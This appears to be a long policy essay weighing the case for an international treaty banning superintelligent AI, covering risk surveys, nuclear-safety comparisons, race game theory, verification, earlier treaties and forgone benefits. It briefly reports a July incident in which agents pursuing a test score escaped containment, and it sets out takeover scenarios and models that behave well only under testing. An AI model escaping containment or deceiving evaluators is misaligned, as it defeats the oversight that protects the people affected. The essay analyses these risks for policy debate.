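Anthropic, however, rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger, after his warning, also called the risk from present models low and said his estimate of more than 10 per cent was about future ones.

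The July attack is good evidence that training does not reliably keep agents within their instructions, and that a leading company can fail to contain them. It also shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale without being told to. But the agents were trying to do well on a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests they wanted power or meant to harm anyone. Supporters of a treaty can reply that a superintelligence might cause a disaster for reasons just as mundane.

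A low risk rating for a current model is also weak evidence about superintelligence. A model can be low-risk because it is well aligned or because it is too weak to do great damage, and only the first reason would carry over to a much more capable system. Both kinds of evidence concern systems that people can still switch off, so neither shows how a superintelligence would behave. They are better evidence about developers. Companies find problems and sometimes hold models back, but in July one company learned of a problem about a week late.

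### Would a failure be permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because people live all over the world and some depend far less than others on modern infrastructure. Even a catastrophe that killed billions would leave survivors, who might be able to rebuild.

An engineered virus or a wave of cyberattacks alone would therefore probably not cause a permanent loss. The loss would be permanent if an opponent remained active afterwards and prevented recovery. The opponent would not need to kill everyone, since people could survive and still permanently lose control of their future. Bengio adds that bargaining works only when neither side is confident of defeating the other, and a superintelligence might be confident of defeating people.

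Optimists reply that even the strongest AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world, which would make dangerous plans easy to stop (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). An AI that relied on humans to run its power stations and chip factories would also have a reason to keep them alive. This dependence offers real protection, but it may be temporary because AI could speed up progress in robotics. Hinton thinks physical action may not be necessary. In NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* he says an AI could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people" and could also design viruses. Chaos is far less severe than extinction, but the premise is only that a failure *could* be permanent. That is plausible, though it assumes abilities that no current system has.

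### Would anyone see the danger coming?

Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before they train it. Bengio recalls that most AI researchers, including himself, had expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away. Scher and colleagues set their limits low because of this uncertainty.

The main alternative is to wait for warnings and act on them. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Some panel members expected such events to trigger protective rules before a much worse one occurred. The July attack had a somewhat similar effect, since OpenAI paused some training and hardened its controls.

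Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, rejects "waiting for another warning shot". He is right that nobody can locate the point of no return exactly or promise a visible warning before it. A sufficiently capable model might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and a feedback loop in AI research might leave only months to respond. But if danger grows gradually, governments will probably see smaller accidents first, and could stop later while sacrificing less. The case for stopping today therefore depends on how abrupt the change would be and how quickly frightened states could agree to stop.

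### How likely do researchers think it is?

The 10 per cent figure comes mostly from surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. One question, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

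AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 for analysis. The median answer to the same question rose to 10 per cent, and the mean to 18.3 per cent.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
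| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 (in Portfolio) | AI researchers, from 1,580 analysed responses | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Expert panel | By 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if rapid |

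The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in respondents' views. Across three versions of the 2024 question, 51 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more, so the median would have been below 10 per cent if a few more had chosen a lower number. The mean hardly changed between the two surveys.

The spread of estimates is more informative. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", so outsiders cannot defer to it as they would to a real consensus. That is fair, but a government told that the chance of extinction is between 1 and 25 per cent still has plenty of reason to act.

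Both AI Impacts surveys have a sampling problem. Only about 10 per cent of those invited took part in 2024, and AI Impacts thinks the sample underrepresents people at frontier companies, who publish less than they used to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also argued that the framing of the 2023 questions encouraged the fear they measured. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the method seem less robust than it is. The wording also combines two outcomes, so someone who expects people to survive under permanent AI rule counts the same as someone who expects them all to die.

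When FRI asked about a catastrophe that most people would survive, the estimated probability was still fairly low for a world with slow AI progress. In FRI's earlier tournament, in 2022, experts put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38 per cent. Most of that record comes from questions that resolve within a few years, so it is unclear how reliable their forecasts for 2100 are.

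Estimates from individual insiders tend to be higher. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 per cent, which he calls "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who says 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Nanda and Irving were interviewed by the non-profit Palisade Research, which admits that its sample is unrepresentative and leans towards safety staff. These people know the technology well, but many chose their jobs because they were already worried.

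*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10.0 per cent from 241 language models given the survey question. Since the models learned from human writing, this mostly shows how widely the figure has spread.

### Ten per cent and nuclear safety limits

Scher and colleagues claim that nuclear regulators and others strictly control risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They do not give a calculation, but it is easy to check. A 10 per cent risk over ten years, Hubinger's lower bound, is about 1 per cent a year:

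1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

Britain's nuclear regulator says the yearly chance of an accident at a site that eventually kills 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000. The estimated chance of extinction from AI is about a thousand times higher, and extinction would kill eight billion people, 80 million times the regulator's threshold of 100 deaths.

The result doesn't depend much on the 10 per cent figure either. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, still five times the British limit for an accident with 100 deaths.

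The comparison has two problems. First, the limit applies to each site, and the world has about 440 reactors. If each ran at the limit, the combined chance would be around 0.4 per cent a year, not far below the AI estimate, so most of the difference is in how many people would die. Second, engineers calculate reactor risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup systems, while the AI figures are opinions. A regulator would not license a reactor on the basis of a survey, but it would also refuse to license one if the engineers disagreed about whether the risk was 1 or 25 per cent.

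States tolerate the risk of nuclear war, so it isn't quite true that no comparable risk is tolerated elsewhere. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former British defence secretary Des Browne writes that it took statecraft, luck and sometimes "the narrowest of margins" to avoid nuclear disaster. Supporters of a treaty can answer that nobody chose this risk after careful thought, and that it is a poor model to copy.

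Browne prefers the example of the first atomic test in 1945. Some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they did the calculations, found this extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Developers of superintelligence cannot do an equivalent calculation, because there is no accepted theory to base one on. This is probably the best form of the fifth premise, since it does not depend on any particular estimate of the risk and makes developers responsible for showing that the risk is low.

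### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because predicting text doesn't give a system a working model of the physical world. He also thinks that intelligence and the desire to dominate are separate, and that engineers can build safe objectives into machines. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, considers language models unreliable at reasoning and expects AGI to need different methods. However, he does not oppose regulation, and he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

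Bengio replies that a machine could be dangerous without understanding the world as people do, because the danger depends on what it can do. It would not need every human ability, since an AI that matched the best AI researchers could be copied hundreds of thousands of times to speed up further progress. LeCun and Marcus may still be right about language models, but then the danger would come from whatever replaces them. Needing a replacement would delay superintelligence, but it would also weaken a treaty built around today's training methods.

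In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They argue that even an intelligent system can do only what its access to money, machines and networks allows, so audits, monitoring and restricted access could keep people in control. They also argue that governments should make society more resilient and avoid concentrating AI in a few hands.

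Scher and colleagues agree that resilience is worth having, but think some attacks, possibly including biological ones, cost much less than defending against them. The July incident supports both sides. The failed containment was an ordinary security problem with ordinary remedies, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but OpenAI still missed the attack despite having strong reasons to apply those remedies.

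Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no record of similar events to learn from and no theory that yields a probability. Supporters of a treaty sometimes answer with the precautionary principle, arguing that when the stakes are this high, the people who want to go ahead should have to show that it is safe. On its own, this principle would rule out almost any new technology, and also a ban, since one can imagine any of them leading to catastrophe. It is more convincing for superintelligence because there is a specific mechanism by which catastrophe could occur, and because developers already see milder versions of the failure in their own models.

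### Other reasons for a halt

Most other large dangers from AI come from people using it as a tool. Scher and colleagues list cyberattacks, biological weapons, economic disruption from rapid automation, and capabilities that tempt a state to strike before its rival gains a decisive advantage. They also worry that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, perhaps one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

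Many experts rank these dangers above loss of control. Researchers at MIT asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, and IDM reports that the experts most often named weapons and cyberattacks as their top concern, followed by the centralisation of power. The experts thought 18 of the 24 were more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, though the definition of catastrophe included losses above $100 billion. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes, and 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly set goals.

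These dangers broaden the support for a treaty, since someone who thinks alignment is easy may still fear a war or a dictatorship. They are weaker reasons for a complete halt, because people could probably recover from most of them and governments have more targeted tools, such as controls on gene synthesis or unemployment insurance. A halt would also leave existing models in use, and these can already do harm. Concentrated power is the exception, because a group with an obedient superintelligence might never lose control of it, and solving alignment would make that outcome easier to bring about.

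### Who may take the risk?

Another argument is that the public has not consented to the risk. If superintelligence might kill everyone, the companies building it are endangering eight billion people, most of whom will never own a share or have a say. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Browne wants a ban until there is scientific agreement on safety and "widespread public consent". According to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, Anthropic plans to warn prospective investors that advanced AI could create catastrophic or existential risks. Investors can decline to invest after such a warning, but the public has no similar way to refuse the risk.

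The argument from consent doesn't require a 10 per cent risk, but it needs some threshold, because every driver puts strangers in slight danger without asking them. Driving is different because the risk is small, most people benefit from it, and elected governments make the rules. Consent also cannot mean that everyone must agree, since one objector could then block the technology and one patient hoping for a cure could block a ban. The reasonable version is that governments that answer to the public should make the decision, rather than companies, and they could choose either to ban the technology or to go ahead.

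Polls suggest that most American adults see a risk that AI will destroy humanity. YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, and 53 per cent said this was somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Public First polled about 2,100 for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, and Kommersant's *Politico* reports that 63 per cent saw a real risk, including 26 per cent who called it moderate. In the same poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31 per cent wanted to continue it.

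The September poll took place within days of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, so respondents may have been unusually anxious. It did not find majority support for a pause. In an AI Policy Institute survey, 83 per cent supported the much looser option of regulating or slowing AI, and 65 per cent said that American companies should pace development even if China did not agree to (NDTV). The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and NDTV gives no sample size. None of these questions covered whether people would accept the costs of a treaty, such as slower medical progress or the risk of a military strike.

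People's answers about extinction may also reflect general unease more than a considered forecast. When FRI asked the public about a far smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, they put the chance at only 35 per cent.

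## Why supporters want a treaty and not national bans

A government could accept the argument from risk and still hesitate to stop alone. If only American companies halted, others could still build superintelligence, and the United States would have given up its lead. Individual developers reason similarly. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believes it would go on without him. This is a collective-action problem in which each developer may prefer that everyone stop, yet keeps going as long as it expects the others to. Unlike a national ban, a treaty lets each state make its own restraint conditional on everyone else's.

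### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives a simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

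Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and on those occasions it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

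(s × e) / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Two bitter rivals (e = 1) with µ = 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five such rivals, 80 per cent of races do. If the two rivals halve their enmity, both choose complete safety.

If the two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because a leader with a close competitor takes more risks to stay ahead. Inspections might therefore speed up a race if they revealed how close a rival was without limiting what it could do next. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing on limits.

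### A two-state example

Teams in this model choose how carefully to race but cannot decline to race, and none of them considers a disaster worse than a bitter rival's victory. A simpler example drops both restrictions. Two states can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. Winning is worth +10, losing −5 and extinction −100. If both race, each wins half the time. Any race, with one state in it or two, carries a chance p of extinction. A state that races alone can therefore expect:

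10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

| What a state does | Expected payoff at p = 5% | Expected payoff at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does its rival | 0 | 0 |
| Races alone | +4.5 | −12 |
| Holds back while its rival races | −9.75 | −24 |
| Races, and so does its rival | −2.6 | −18 |

At 5 per cent, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields +4.5 and holding back yields 0. If the rival races, racing yields −2.6 and holding back yields −9.75. So both states race, and both end up worse off than if they had both held back, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Neither state can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless the expected penalty for cheating is larger than the gain. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to be more than 9 to outweigh the gain of 4.5.

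At 20 per cent, neither state wants to race if it trusts the other to hold back. But a state that expects its rival to race will race too, because racing then gives it −18 and holding back gives it −24. This is an assurance game, so a treaty mainly has to reassure each state that the other will hold back. Each will do so if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to hold back.

When p exceeds 9.1 per cent, a state no longer gains by racing while its rival holds back. At 10 per cent, the figure that supporters often cite, a state would need to be 87 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, so even a small doubt could restart the race. Below 2.4 per cent, both states would expect to do better by racing than by holding back together, so neither would want a treaty. What a treaty has to do therefore depends on how large its members believe the risk is and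 whether they agree.

These payoffs are invented, and the thresholds depend on them. If winning were worth 20, a state would gain by racing alone as long as the risk was below about 17 per cent, so the decision depends on estimates of superintelligence's military value as well as its danger. The example also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer raised the risk from 20 per cent to more than about 26 per cent, a state would do best to hold back even while its rival raced, and a national ban would make sense without a treaty.

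Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China is so dangerous that it is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They also doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. If they are right about that, penalties would not be enough to make a treaty hold in a prisoner's dilemma.

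Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine states of unequal strength. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing removes that risk but slows a state down. The paper's formulas, with the lower of its two settings for technological uncertainty, can be applied to two equal states in a winner-takes-all race. A mutual pause is then stable once the loss from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. At about 8.9 times, each state would pause whatever the other did. When one state leads, the temptation to race falls mostly on the other. The leader can be careful because it would probably win anyway, while the state behind has its best chance of winning if it takes fewer precautions.

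Pausing is more attractive in the model than it would be under a long prohibition, because a state that pauses can still win safely later. The model also assumes that the harm from losing control is known, so states cannot disagree about it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

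### How long could the United States pause alone?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it would hold until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

Most measurements in months are close to the first estimate. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. For models with published weights, including many of China's best, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May. The gap may since have widened. In late November,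 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested it could reach nine months, because the United States had tightened export controls and American companies were making it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation.

China looks almost level with the US on other measures. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7 per cent gap, citing Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of about 3 per cent on LiveBench in October, with DeepSeek scoring 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. But on a different index, quoted by Tom's Hardware, the best Chinese model had 47 points and Anthropic's best had 65. The percentage gap depends heavily on the test. Where the leading models already get most questions right, a model that is many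 months behind can score only a few points lower. The estimates in months are therefore more useful for judging how long a pause could last.

Even an accurate figure shows only when Chinese developers would reach the level at which American developers stopped. Nobody knows how far that level is from superintelligence. Many people believe that Chinese companies rely on distillation, though several of the companies deny it. If they do, they might take longer to catch up during a pause than the gap suggests, because they would have no new American models to learn from.

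Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans overrate China's advantages. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power. If no lead ever feels sufficient, a government that waits for one will never slow down. Export controls may lengthen the lead, but they probably also increase enmity between competitors, which leads them to take risks in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

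### The case that rivals will not be bound

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that a treaty would mostly restrain the countries that keep their word. They think the American lead is valuable because AI already helps the United States with cyber defence, autonomous weapons, medicine and science, and because whoever controls the technology will gain power from it. China is building data centres and networks across the developing world, and if American companies fell behind, Beijing would have more say over how other countries use AI and the norms that go with it.

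McBride and Thierer doubt that China would accept real limits, since it refused to sign even a non-binding document on military AI. They argue that states cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened, and that authoritarian governments use international agreements to weaken liberal norms, as Russia and China have done with rules for the internet. Checking compliance would also require deep access to models, data and code. Companies refused to give even the first AI safety institutes early access, so rival states would be unlikely to get more. Nuclear weapons were easier to monitor because their components were scarce, expensive or bulky, whereas McBride and Thierer expect the cost of training advanced AI to fall quickly. They conclude that if the United States accepted limits, others would catch up or overtake it, which would be disastrous for its security.

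McBride and Thierer's point that people cannot agree what "safe" or "aligned" means, even within one country, applies to agreements about values but not to a cap on training compute. The warning about being overtaken applies only if rivals keep developing AI, which a treaty is supposed to prevent. The point about cheating is harder to answer, because a secret project is easier to hide in a country without a free press or independent courts, and that country's promise would therefore give less assurance. McBride and Thierer also regard the extinction argument as hypothetical, and anyone who thinks the risk is low enough would reject a treaty even if every state obeyed it.

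Racing is dangerous even for the state in front. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States might lose the race, that either side might lose control of its AI, and that the race itself could cause a war. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might strike first, or hand nuclear decisions to fast but unreliable machines. Adding the risk of war to the two-state example would make racing less attractive at every value of p.

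Rendall and colleagues also say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, whereas a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024. An openly declared American race could therefore give China a reason to start its own. However, Roussel and colleagues cite the chief executive of Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Although this is one company's plan and not a national strategy, the state could adopt it fairly quickly.

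### Would a state that understood the danger cheat?

MIRI responds to the rival-states objection in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, because a superintelligence it built would kill its own people. It compares this with North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them, since its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war.

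The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. North Korea built the bomb but has not used it in war, while building superintelligence is itself the dangerous step. A treaty on superintelligence would therefore fail if it worked only as well as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left before it tested a bomb.

The reply also depends on how dangerous governments think superintelligence is. It concedes that a state might be reckless enough to try building it if the state saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but argues that the evidence shows something much closer to certain death. The MIRI draft, however, is meant to persuade governments that put the risk at only 10 per cent, and at that level the two-state example only narrowly avoids being a prisoner's dilemma.

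Now suppose that one state puts the risk at 20 per cent and the other puts it at 5. The optimistic state races whatever the other does. The worried state knows this, and by its own estimate it does better to race (−18) than to be left behind (−24). So both race, although both would prefer joint restraint. Real governments could easily disagree more than this, since AI researchers do.

For such cases, *If Anyone Builds It* falls back on enforcement. If the leaders of several great powers believed their survival was at stake and made clear that they would act, a sceptical leader would probably not want to test them. This is plausible if the sceptic leads a small state surrounded by worried large ones, but much less so if the sceptic leads the United States or China. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something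 that looks harmless, though they think it more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Between the two countries that matter most, a treaty would have to rely mainly on persuasion and on checks that both sides trust.

### Why checking is conceivable

Checking compliance may be possible because frontier training needs thousands of chips that are scarce, expensive and hard to hide. The MIRI draft would track the chips in several ways at once, so anyone cheating would have to evade every method. Counting chips requires less access to company secrets than judging whether a model is aligned, which answers part of McBride and Thierer's objection. Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were being used for, and the drafters accept that sensitive information could leak.

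Export controls have shown that knowing where a chip is does not always reveal who uses it. According to Tom's Hardware, it was an open secret that data centres elsewhere in Asia rented computing power to Chinese companies. Each side would also suspect the other of hiding chips bought before the treaty. Chips that reported their own use would help, but that technology is at an early stage, and an owner could refuse to install the necessary software.

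Several developments could make checking compliance much harder. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed to violate a treaty. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, and if China built a complete supply chain of its own, the records of Taiwanese and Dutch suppliers would be less useful for estimating how many chips it had. Scher and colleagues doubt that any large secret state facilities exist today, but governments may build some as they come to see AI as a military asset.

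Changes in training would also make it harder for inspectors to distinguish permitted use from forbidden training. Qian quotes an estimate that the later phases of training took about 5 per cent of the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and will take 55 per cent by late 2026. In much of this work, the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the attempts looks a lot like ordinary use of a finished model.

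### How earlier treaties have fared

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and most experts think it has kept the number of nuclear states down. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s as a member, while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the International Atomic Energy Agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity. An AI treaty that checked only registered data centres could miss secret ones in the same way.

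Four new nuclear states in half a century is a fairly good record, but the same record would be a failure for superintelligence, because the drafters think a single one built anywhere could be as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war. An imperfect treaty could still be useful if it delayed superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that a delay of eighty years might well be enough.

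The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, supports McBride and Thierer more clearly. It bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped found it, then secretly expanded its own programme until tens of thousands of people worked there. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Some of those involved later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. Without inspections, the treaty did not reassure the Soviet side or restrain it. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the talks collapsed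 in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has done much better. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and production of the main chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

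Two features of that case would be hard to reproduce for AI. CFC-11 escapes into the air, where any country can measure it, but an illegal training run leaves no such trace outside the building. Companies also had affordable substitutes for the banned chemicals, so governments gave up little by complying. Specialised AI could replace some, but probably not all, of what people hope to get from superintelligence, and the motive to cheat would grow with the perceived value of the rest.

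## The benefits a ban could delay or forgo

A treaty against building AGI would delay its benefits, or prevent them altogether if the treaty were permanent. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) accept that not building AGI would avoid its harms, but they reject this as a plan because they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks if developers take suitable precautions. They wrote the paper for Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But some people who fear the technology also expect a lot of good from it. Chan and colleagues, including Hinton and Bengio, think that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures years or decades sooner.

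### Medicine and longer life

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), argues that powerful AI could achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would achieve in 50 to 100. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would choose experiments, direct the people or robots carrying them out, and invent new methods.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei infers that a large supply of talented AI researchers could make such discoveries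 at least ten times as fast, so a decade would bring a century of progress. He doubts that AI could make that much progress in a single year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments on cells and animals take time.

McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, summarises the results Amodei hopes for, including preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei also thinks lifespans could double to about 150, because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. That comparison is weak because most of the earlier gain came from saving children and young adults from infections. Living to 150 would require slowing ageing, and nobody has shown that any treatment does that in people.

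Clinical trials are the most obvious obstacle, since they often take years and most drugs that enter them fail. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Trials of more effective drugs can indeed be smaller, because the number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Amodei also points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. But a trial of a drug against ageing would take years however well the drug worked, because ageing is slow. Amodei hopes that better laboratory models or simulations could replace some of the waiting. Chan and colleagues, however, warn that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

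Amodei admits that he used no rigorous method to make his list of predictions. His reasoning is plausible, but the tenfold figure is a guess by someone whose company sells AI.

### Scientific discovery

AGI could speed up science because developers could run many copies at once, and each copy could draw on the literature of every field. Shah and colleagues also expect AI to design experiments and run them with robots. As an early example, they cite a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million new crystals in 2023, 380,000 of them stable.

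A prediction is only the first step, however. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predicted crystals in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. The evidence for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is much stronger. In competitions, judges compared its predictions with shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and most matched closely. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

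Results are easiest to confirm in mathematics. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found solutions that others had already published. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 produced a proof for another Erdős problem, number 728, for which mathematicians could find no earlier solution. A second AI system rewrote the proof so that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify every step, though this check doesn't show whether the result matters.

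In biology, it can be hard to tell what the AI contributed. In early 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on its Gemini model, generated a hypothesis about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The hypothesis matched what José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had found through years of experiments but had not yet published. However, the system had access to an earlier paper by the team that contained part of the answer.

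Evidence from patients is rarer still. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug against a fatal scarring of the lungs. In its 71-patient trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, lung capacity rose over 12 weeks by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on a placebo. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether patients live longer. The AI was specialised, like AlphaFold, which Amodei himself calls "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". AlphaFold's success is evidence that AI can transform parts of biology, at least some of them without AGI.

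### Economic growth

AGI could raise growth by doing the work that people do now, so the workforce could grow as fast as firms could build chips and robots. It could also do research, which makes other work more productive. Shah and colleagues cite a calculation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that if AGI gave everyone on Earth a respectable living standard by rich-country norms, world output would rise tenfold, a gain worth about $13,500 trillion today. That is the value of an extra $675 trillion a year for ever, discounted at 5 per cent (675 / 0.05), so it assumes the whole increase arrives at once.

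Economists' forecasts vary enormously, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes them as "radically assumption-sensitive".

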